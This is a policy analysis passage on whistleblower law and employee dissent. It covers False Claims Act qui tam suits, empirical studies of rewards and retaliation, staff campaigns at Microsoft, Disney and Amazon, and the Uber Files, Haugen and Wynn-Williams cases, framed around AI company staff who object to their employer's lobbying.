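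The Florida court must now consider two further arguments, based on the Vesting and Take Care clauses (Cleary Gottlieb, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). These clauses give the president executive power and require the president to see that the laws are carried out. Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that litigates for business interests, contends that private relators use this power without presidential oversight. It made the argument in a case against the drug maker Janssen over off-label marketing of two HIV drugs. The government had not joined that suit, but a jury returned a $1.64 billion verdict, according to National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026). An appeals court heard the case this year but has since sent it to a mediator.

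Supreme Court Justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have expressed doubts about qui tam suits. The Court most often steps in when appeals courts disagree, and *Zafirov* avoided a disagreement, so Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) predicts that any final ruling will be delayed. For now, whistleblowers can still bring these suits anywhere in the country. If Congress or a state copied the mechanism for AI, it would be adopting something the Supreme Court may yet strike down. The SEC's awards don't raise the same problem, because the SEC itself brings the case.

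The government's control over qui tam suits is the best answer to the constitutional objection, but that control can hurt whistleblowers. In September 2020 Brook Jackson took a job with Ventavia, a contractor running three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported breaches of the trial's procedures to her managers for about two weeks, then contacted the FDA. Ventavia fired her that day. She filed a qui tam suit, which the government at first left to her. It later asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden the agencies involved. The Fifth Circuit allowed the dismissal on November 13, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*.

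Jackson's separate claim of retaliation also failed, because she had not adequately alleged that she was trying to stop a fraud on the government, or that Ventavia knew she was. The act protects people who try to stop false claims, so a complaint about bad procedures may not qualify. An AI engineer who objects to sloppy safety testing under a federal contract could go unprotected for the same reason. The government might also have its own reasons to end a suit against a company whose models the military uses.

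### Who exposes fraud, and whether rewards help

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) wrote the best-known study of how corporate fraud comes to light, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which covers large US companies from 1996 to 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles on each of the remaining 216 cases to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud.

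Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, industry regulators and the media 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the SEC 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues say this is partly because employees come across evidence in their work, while outsiders have to search for it. The same is true of lobbying at AI companies, where a policy analyst sees the draft letters but a reporter has to find someone who will describe them.

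The study also found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and a qui tam reward is therefore more likely, but only 14 percent in all other industries. The gap remained after adjustments for several of the many other differences between healthcare and other industries. By contrast, the study found no evidence that the protection from retaliation in Sarbanes-Oxley had any effect. That result is weaker because the data ended two years after the act passed, but it suggests that lawmakers should not expect a ban on retaliation to produce many reports by itself.

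Dyck and colleagues compared industries, so they could not rule out that something else about healthcare made its employees speak up. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a stronger test. It covers more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court decisions, made at different times during that period, increased what whistleblowers in particular regions could expect to win, and the paper compares courts in those regions with courts elsewhere before and after each decision.

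In one study, whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits where potential rewards rose. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, and slightly more suits ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra suits were not the bad ones critics of rewards predict. Employees also did not become less likely to raise the problem inside the company first, as many fear they will. The effect on the number of suits is modest, and the study could not include complaints that never reached a court.

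*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 people behind 17 drug-industry settlements, including the Neurontin case. All 26 said the reward had not motivated them, and only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had followed the advice of family or friends. People may be reluctant to admit that money mattered. Larger rewards could also encourage suits by giving lawyers, who often take such cases for a share of the winnings, more reason to accept them.

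### What it cost them

Many of the drug-industry whistleblowers suffered damage to their careers and health. Of the 26, 22 had worked for the company they reported, and 18 of those had first tried to fix the problem internally. Companies dismissed the complaints of twelve and ordered them to do as they were told. Eighteen described pressure from the company afterwards, including threats, bribes and firing, and five said it had blocked them from other jobs. Thirteen of the 26 had stress-related health problems. Their cases lasted 4.9 years on average, and by the end only two of the 22 still worked in the industry. The median payment was $3 million after tax and legal fees. Most thought this didn't make up for the damage to their careers, though 22 of the 26 still believed they had done something important.

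Dey and colleagues found milder consequences in a larger group. According to the whistleblowers' own court filings, companies fired more than a third of them and left 21 percent alone. But among 89 whose careers the economists could follow on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52 percent of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones. The economists also estimated that, as much as ten years later, whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6 percent, or $6,500, lower than that of similar colleagues at the same companies. The expected reward was about $140,000.

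The two studies disagree partly because they looked at different people. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed only winners of large cases against drug companies, who had spent years as central witnesses and had sometimes worn hidden microphones for the FBI. Dey and colleagues included people whose suits failed, and they used profiles from a networking site, whose members may have had better careers than non-members. They also estimated income from each person's neighbourhood, which would miss the loss of stock options.

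That omission matters for AI companies, where stock is a large part of pay. OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 was more than ten times the expected reward of $140,000 under the False Claims Act, so the reward is unlikely to persuade someone who would forfeit that much stock. The very large payments that make the news are rare. The successful qui tam whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues collected $46.7 million on average, but they had won cases against some of the biggest companies in the country.

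An AI company would find it harder than a drug maker would to keep a leading researcher from getting another job, because rival labs want to hire them. It might find this easier with policy staff, whose next employer may be a trade association or lobbying firm that has the company as a client.

People new to a job may be more likely to notice misconduct. Of the 22 employees whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed, 16 discovered the misconduct after joining the company or being promoted. Many researchers at AI companies have been in their jobs for less than a year, so they should also be well placed to notice problems, provided they can see the lobbying.

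### What could carry over to AI staff

Every successful case in these studies needed an agency that could investigate and punish. The SEC can demand documents and fine a company. Qui tam cases are about nine times as likely to settle when the Justice Department supports them, though the department also picks the stronger cases. The nearest equivalent for American AI staff is California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53. No federal agency has comparable powers over the safety of AI models, so a federal ban on retaliation would protect people who reported a dangerous model but would not make any agency responsible for acting on their reports. An agency can also keep its powers but use them less, as the SEC has done recently.

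Rewards could also carry over to AI, as the New York City bills propose, but they would have to be much larger than existing AI penalties allow. Even a 30 percent share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, a fifth of the average OpenAI employee's stock compensation for one year. A reward might still tempt junior staff and contractors, who earn far less and can least afford to lose their jobs. Protecting unvested stock would probably do more to encourage senior researchers to speak up.

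Whistleblower rewards and agency enforcement both depend on a company having broken the law. A reward is a share of a penalty. A company that lobbies lawfully against a safety bill pays no penalty, so there is no reward for an employee who reports it and no case for an agency to open.

The ban on silencing is the exception, because Foot Locker's contract itself broke Rule 21F-17. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI companies that covered communication with members of Congress and state legislatures about pending bills. The rule would apply whether or not the company's position on a bill was lawful. No exit agreement could then forbid an employee from telling a senator's office that the company's public reasons for opposing a bill were not the ones executives gave internally. The rule would need an exception for trade secrets, and companies would probably try to stretch that exception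 to cover their political plans.

Lawmakers could also change what counts as a violation. Franklin had a case because a rule barred drug companies from promoting unapproved uses, and Medicaid's payment terms turned breaches of it into false claims. If AI companies had to disclose the groups they fund to campaign on AI policy, a hidden payment like OpenAI's to the children's coalition would be a violation, though the company's position on the bill would not be. Staff in California who knew of such a payment could then report it under section 1102.5, and a share of the penalty could go to them.

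## Have staff elsewhere changed or exposed their company's politics?

Staff at Microsoft, Disney and Amazon have objected to political conduct that was legal, as most objectors at AI companies do, and all three companies changed something in response. Those disputes date from 2019 to 2022, so it is easier to see which concessions lasted. Three former employees of Uber and Facebook went further and disclosed how their companies dealt with governments. Legislators learned a lot from them, but most of the laws that followed had already been proposed.

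### Microsoft's PAC

In early 2021 more than 3,000 employees, shareholders and family members were contributing to Microsoft's corporate PAC. After a mob attacked the US Capitol on January 6 and many Republican members of Congress still voted to object to Joe Biden's election, Microsoft paused the PAC's donations while it decided what to do. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on January 21 that 20 percent of the PAC's donations over the previous four years had gone to members who had objected, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft halts donations through 2022 to lawmakers who opposed Biden certification*.

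Microsoft held six listening sessions over two weeks. About 300 employees attended, including some who did not contribute to the PAC. Humphries (2021), who ran the company's US government affairs, announced the outcome on February 5 in *Changes to political giving*. For the whole 2022 election cycle, the PAC would give nothing to members of Congress who had objected to certifying the 2020 presidential election, or to state officials and organisations that had supported the objections. Humphries also promised a separate fund for people who would rather support voting rights and campaign finance reform than give to candidates.

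Axios' *Microsoft ends donations to lawmakers who refused to certify election* (2021) reported that the riot had already led Microsoft to pause its giving and that other companies were reconsidering theirs, so staff did not start this process. Humphries wrote that the measures had broad support in the sessions, but Microsoft organised the sessions, so outsiders cannot tell how much these changed the decision. The suspension also had an end date, and Axios noted that normal giving might resume afterwards.

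In 2019 the PAC made two quieter reforms that may be more useful to a dissenter. It began reporting its donations every month and set up an advisory council of employees, which let contributors question a gift without waiting for a crisis.

### Why a corporate PAC needs its staff

A company has a financial reason to hold such meetings. Li (2018), in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, studied PACs that donate to politicians of either party to gain access. These PACs depend on voluntary contributions, mainly from employees and others connected to the organisation. Li found that when a PAC gave to the party a donor opposed, that donor's contributions fell relative to those of other donors over the same period.

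That result would be hard to explain if donors paid no attention to where the money went. Li surveyed contributors to corporate PACs and found that they knew how their PAC divided its gifts between the parties. In an experiment within the survey, contributors reacted the same way as donors did in the real donation data. Li argues that this constraint helps explain why interest groups give candidates much less than the law allows, whereas the usual explanation is that the gifts achieve little.

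Staff can therefore put pressure on a corporate PAC without a petition or a meeting. But the study measured loyalty to a party, and contributors may react less strongly to a donation that helps defeat one bill. If critics stop contributing, the remaining contributors will tend to agree with the managers who choose the candidates. The PAC would have less money but face fewer objections to how it spends it.

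A super PAC with a few rich donors does not depend on employee contributions as a corporate PAC does. An individual can give a corporate PAC at most $5,000 a year, so 5,000 employees would have to give the maximum to match the Brockmans' $25 million gift to Leading the Future. OpenAI staff had no contribution to withhold from that super PAC. They could only try to change Brockman's mind, and had even less influence over its other main donor, Andreessen Horowitz, which does not employ them.

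### Disney and the Florida bill

In early 2022 Florida's legislature passed the Parental Rights in Education bill, which banned teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in kindergarten through third grade. Opponents called it the "Don't Say Gay" bill. Disney, whose largest resort is in Florida, had taken no public position. Its chief executive, Bob Chapek, told staff by email that corporate statements could backfire and that Disney could do more to change the culture through its films and television.

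LGBTQ employees at Disney objected on Slack, in emails to senior managers and sometimes on social media, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney had a tight-lipped employee culture. Then Florida happened* (2022). Staff at Pixar and other divisions wrote letters asking executives to act. This was unusual because Disney employees rarely criticised management in public. Chapek was also in a weak position because he was fairly new to the job and had already annoyed staff by moving theme-park designers to Florida.

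Chapek gave way on March 11. He apologised to employees, paused all of Disney's political donations in Florida and promised more support for groups fighting similar bills in other states (Palmeri, 2022, *Disney CEO apologizes to staff for stance on Florida LGBTQ bill*). He also promised "a new framework for our political giving" (Fortune, 2022). Chapek said that Disney had worked against the bill behind the scenes (PBS), so part of what staff won was a move from private lobbying to open opposition.

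The well-known walkout came on March 22, eleven days after Chapek's reversal, so it cannot have caused it. About 100 people gathered outside Disney's animation building in Burbank, and 50 to 75 employees and supporters met in a Los Angeles park. One person protested outside Walt Disney World in Florida. Disney employed nearly 200,000 people, but many office staff were working from home, and the organisers had asked them to join by marking themselves "busy". The earlier letters and messages had been more effective than the demonstration.

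The protesters asked Disney to indefinitely stop, not just pause, donations to politicians who had voted for the bill, and to end all investment in Florida until the state repealed it, according to Fox Business' *Disney employees are walking out to demand more LGBTQ support* (2022). Other employees published an open letter calling for a "politically neutral Disney" and complained that their colleagues assumed everyone shared their views. A company that takes a side on a bill because its staff asked may be following only the staff who spoke up.

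Florida's government then punished the company. Disney's supporters had controlled the board of the special district that provides Disney World with services such as firefighting and planning. The Republican legislature voted on party lines to end this arrangement, and Governor Ron DeSantis appointed a new board (Metro Weekly, 2024). Disney sued, arguing that the state had violated its right to free speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2024, and Disney appealed.

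The two sides settled their state lawsuits that March. Disney dropped its federal appeal in June, after the new board approved a development agreement. According to ABC News' *With deal done, Disney withdraws lawsuit, ending last conflict with DeSantis*, Disney agreed to invest $17 billion in the resort over two decades, donate up to 100 acres for infrastructure and give at least half of its construction projects to Florida companies. In return, it received permission for a fifth major theme park and about 13,000 more hotel rooms.

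Little of what Disney's staff won survived. The bill became law, and Disney had promised Florida billions of dollars, although protesters had asked it to stop investing there. Disney had called its pause on donations temporary. After the March settlement, the chairman of Florida's Republican Party said he would welcome Disney's donations again, and Disney's shareholders rejected a proposal for more openness about political giving, according to Florida Politics.

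The new board was the most lasting result, and nobody on the staff had asked for it. Disney learned, as Anthropic did after refusing the Pentagon's terms, that a government can punish a company for its political position. Executives elsewhere can now cite Disney's experience when employees ask them to take a political position.

### Amazon's climate campaign

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice began in late 2018. Its members first filed a shareholder proposal asking Amazon for a public plan to reduce its dependence on fossil fuels and prepare for extreme weather, and more than 7,600 employees signed an open letter supporting it. While the proposal was pending, Amazon promised to make half of its shipments carbon-neutral by 2030. The staff called this inadequate. Shareholders voted the proposal down on May 22, 2019, EcoWatch reported.

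On September 9 the group announced a walkout for September 20. On September 19 Amazon's founder and chief executive, Jeff Bezos, launched a Climate Pledge committing the company to net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. Amazon also promised to buy 100,000 electric vans and run entirely on renewable energy by 2030, according to Scientific American's *Amazon Workers Win Climate Dispute, But It Is “Not Enough”*. As many as 2,000 employees still walked out the next day.

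The sequence suggests that the threat of a walkout mattered more than the walkout itself, at least for the timing. The threat probably did not produce the whole plan. Amazon had already put $440 million into Rivian, the company that would build the vans, in February. It also lagged its largest competitor, Walmart, which had measured and published its emissions since 2008. The staff's deadline may have led Bezos to announce in September a plan that Amazon would otherwise have announced later, and perhaps with less ambition.

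Staff also made a demand about politics, objecting that Amazon had given money to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a lobbying group that disputes climate science, and to 68 members of Congress who had voted against climate legislation in 2018. Bezos said he would "look very carefully" at whether the company's contributions had gone to climate change deniers. Unlike the pledge on emissions, that promise had no deadline or target. Bezos's answer was probably vaguer because Amazon could present electric vans as a good investment, while cutting off 68 members of Congress would have lost it support on tax, antitrust and every other issue they vote on.

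Shareholders gave the group even less support in May 2020, when its new proposal, on pollution from Amazon's aircraft and trucks in communities of colour, won 6 percent of the vote. By then the company had fired two of the group's leaders, Maren Costa and Emily Cunningham, GeekWire reported.

Amazon dismissed the two in April 2020, after they criticised its treatment of warehouse workers during the pandemic. A year later the National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, according to Day (2021), in *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says*. Claims Journal (2021) reports that Amazon settled in September 2021, agreeing to pay their lost wages and to post a notice to its technology and warehouse staff across the country.

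That remedy came 17 months after the firings, and it depended on the subject of their last campaign, which was pandemic safety in a warehouse. Section 7 plainly covers complaints about that, but it would probably not have covered objections to Amazon's gifts to members of Congress.

The group survived the firings and walked out again in May 2023, this time over both climate policy and an order to return to the office, Fortune (2023) reported. Combining the causes made sense because about 27,000 layoffs had damaged morale, and office attendance is more clearly a matter of working conditions than emissions are.

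### Mark MacGann and the Uber Files

From 2014 to 2016, Mark MacGann was Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, responsible for government relations in more than 40 countries. In 2022 he exposed that lobbying by giving the Guardian more than 124,000 emails, messages and other company records. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which coordinated reporting in 29 countries. The first stories appeared on July 10, and MacGann identified himself as the source the next day.

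ICIJ's *Ex-Uber lobbyist Mark MacGann comes forward as source of the Uber Files* describes how the records gave an unusually complete account of a company's lobbying. MacGann pressed Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, to change a regulatory decree in Uber's favour. Neelie Kroes, a former European Commissioner, pressed Dutch politicians to make the regulator and police "back off". Uber paid a senior Russian banker $300,000 to lobby on taxi legislation, though its lawyers feared the payment might look like a bribe. Executives cited violence against Uber drivers to argue for friendlier rules, and the company used a "kill switch" to cut off access to its data when police raided its offices.

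A lobbying register would have shown almost none of this. It might list a meeting with a minister, but not what the company offered or whether it believed its own arguments. MacGann said Uber lied when it told governments that its drivers would benefit economically. Only someone who had taken part could have given that evidence, and MacGann accepted part of the blame.

MacGann had little legal protection. He says the data was lawfully his because most of it was on equipment he owned. He could also point to the EU's whistleblower directive, but he calls it "extraordinarily weak" in Nieman Reports' *‘I Felt That I Had to Correct the Record’*. Some governments missed the deadline for putting it into national law, and in 2025 the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million for its delay, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

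On the day MacGann went public, Uber's lawyers wrote that the company intended to sue him under his contract's confidentiality clause. The clause set a penalty of €30,000 a day, which the lawyers wanted to count from the day he handed over the data in January. At that rate he would already have owed roughly €5 million, though MacGann recalls a figure above €40 million. Uber did not sue, which MacGann credits to reporters at the Guardian and the Washington Post, who warned the company that a lawsuit would be the next front-page story. He says Uber never withdrew the threat.

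Uber also questioned his motives. Its spokeswoman said that MacGann had praised the company when he left, then sued it over a bonus, and had spoken out only after receiving a €550,000 settlement. MacGann replied that he had contacted the Guardian five months before Uber settled. The documents' authenticity did not depend on his motives, but an insider who brings only recollections is much more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

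The official inquiries confirmed much of the reporting and found almost no illegality by politicians. A French parliamentary committee concluded in July 2023 that Macron and Uber had an "opaque but privileged relationship", but it did not find that he had acted unlawfully or gained personally, ICIJ reported. The committee examined a secret bargain over UberPop, a service that let almost anyone work as an occasional driver without a license. Uber announced that it was suspending the service, apparently because of public anger, but privately obtained looser driver training requirements in return. The committee also found 34 exchanges between Uber and the president's office from 2018 to 2022, mostly after the leaked records end. The leak had prompted legislators to ask for evidence that MacGann never had.

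A committee of the Brussels regional parliament also found no illegal acts by ministers, but it found that the region lacked a proper framework for lobbying, according to Belga's *Uber Files committee finds no illegal practices by Brussels government members*. The EU's anti-fraud office did not confirm the allegations against Kroes. The European Commission said that in 2018, four years before the leak, it had tightened its rules on former commissioners' jobs. Most of what MacGann exposed was questionable but lawful, and the same would usually be true of lobbying that staff at an AI company object to.

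The EU's Platform Work Directive, which people sometimes link to the Uber Files, was first proposed in late 2021, months before the leak, according to *EU Platform Work Directive* by the employment law firm Littler. The directive presumes that workers for apps such as Uber are employees if the company directs and controls them, and it bans dismissal by algorithm. MacGann did try to influence it, telling the French committee in March 2023 that France was helping to weaken it, ICIJ reported. A year later governments agreed on a version that left the test of employment largely to each country.

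Governments have been slow to apply even the weakened directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to 444's Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch found that eight governments had not published a draft law as of late November. The leak may have kept attention on platform work during the negotiations, but it did not stop governments from weakening the directive or missing the deadline.

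### Frances Haugen and Facebook's research

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook, now Meta, who worked on misinformation and then on counter-espionage. When she left in 2021, she took thousands of internal documents, and the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based partly on them that September. The stories dealt mainly with the company's products. One reported that the company's own researchers had concluded that Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health.

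The documents mattered to legislators, who could compare them with what Facebook had been telling them. Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, told a Senate subcommittee that the company withheld vital information from governments and had misled the public about its research on children. She asked for a law giving independent researchers full access to its data, because "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook". An AI researcher who knows that a company's test results contradict what its lobbyists say would be in a similar position.

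The company's response also revealed how it lobbied. The day after Haugen appeared on television, its Washington staff began telling Republicans and conservative groups that she was trying to help Democrats. Lobbyists later warned Democratic aides that Republicans cared most about Facebook's ban on praise for Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager who had shot dead two people during unrest in Wisconsin. People from both parties told the Journal that Facebook wanted to stop them from uniting behind tougher rules, according to *Facebook's pushback*, Fox Business' republication of the report.

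Facebook had also used outside experts to reassure Congress. At a hearing on September 30, its head of safety pointed to an advisory board of internet-safety groups. Facebook paid each group $25,000 a year. Several members of the board had not seen the research on teenage girls and were surprised to read about it. Staff who know what an adviser was not shown can warn legislators not to rely on that adviser's name.

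Haugen relied on securities law. Because Facebook's shares were publicly traded, she could report it to the SEC for misleading investors, and she did so through Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) lists the subjects of her disclosures, including political division, human trafficking and teenagers' mental health. None of these is a financial matter in itself, but she argued that Facebook's statements about them had deceived shareholders, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Transparency, Profits, Safety, and Democracy*.

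That theory gave a regulator grounds to investigate a danger to the public. But it protected only her reports to the SEC, not her giving company documents to a newspaper. Facebook considered suing her but decided that a lawsuit would look like an attempt to silence a whistleblower. As in MacGann's case, publicity restrained the company where the law might not have.

Haugen's disclosures probably had more effect on legislation than anyone else's in this group. Britain's Parliament was already examining a draft online safety bill. In December 2021, a committee recommended that companies give the regulator data such as the share of their users who are children, and that they find and reduce "reasonably foreseeable harm". The committee's chairman said these changes stemmed from the Journal's reporting. EU governments also settled their differences over a draft social media law after the disclosures,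 though the timing alone does not prove that she caused this. The EU's Digital Services Act became law in 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023.

Congress held four hearings on the issues by the end of 2021 but passed no law on them that year. One Senate aide estimated that members had proposed at least 30 bills, which gave the company's lobbyists many disagreements to exploit. In London and Brussels, Haugen's evidence reached legislators who were already working on a single text. A disclosure about AI lobbying would probably be most useful at that stage, when a committee has a draft it can still amend.

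After the leak, Facebook made another one harder by letting only the people directly involved see discussions of sensitive research. Its lawyers also reviewed some of the research and sometimes asked researchers to remove examples of problems. The share of staff who reported optimism fell by 10 percentage points, but within a couple of months employees were asking executives more about pay than about the company's effect on society. The company had paused work on a version of Instagram for children, but Zuckerberg refused to cancel it.

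### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the arbitrator

Facebook fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy, in 2017 and agreed to pay her $780,000 in exchange for her promise not to disparage the company and to settle disputes before a private arbitrator instead of in court. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025. Meta, by then a developer of frontier AI, filed an emergency motion, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks, according to Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*.

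The next month, with the order still in force, she testified to a US Senate subcommittee about Facebook's dealings with China. She alleges that the company tried to enter the Chinese market by developing censorship tools that met the government's requirements. If so, Facebook was lobbying a foreign government by offering to change its product, which no American lobbying report would reveal. Meta strongly disputes her account, and several former colleagues have publicly contradicted parts of the book. She worked on these matters herself, but her claims are harder for outsiders to judge than MacGann's huge archive was.

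The order binds Wynn-Williams but not her publisher, so the book has stayed on sale. TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"* (2026) reports that in May 2026 she sat silently on stage at the Hay Festival in Wales while two other speakers discussed the book. The maximum penalty is $50,000 per breach, so 16 breaches could cost her more than Meta paid her. Her lawyer says the order applies whether or not what she says is true. Meta says the arbitrator, not the company, imposed the restriction, according to International Business Times' *Meta Legal Threat Forces Facebook Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams into Silence*.

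In June 2026 she sued Meta in a California federal court, arguing that it had violated her First Amendment rights by using an arbitrator to silence her (Law360, *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*). That argument is difficult to make against a private company. In August she asked the judge to throw out the arbitrator's preliminary decision, and Meta answered that she had accepted arbitration when she took the payment (Law360, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). The full arbitration hearing was due in October.

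Her disclosures have not affected legislation as clearly as Haugen's did, and the order may be part of the reason. CzechCrunch's *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga* reports her complaint that Meta and the arbitrator read the order so broadly that almost any public appearance about the technology business might count as promotion. Her lawyers say it has kept her out of public debates and made finding work practically impossible. Legislators can still hear from her at a formal hearing, but much of the persuasion around a bill happens in interviews, conferences and campaign meetings.

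Of the three, the two who had worked in government relations faced contract claims, and Haugen did not. The exit terms that OpenAI and Anthropic dropped in 2024 may therefore matter more to a future critic of their lobbying than any statute Haugen or MacGann could cite.
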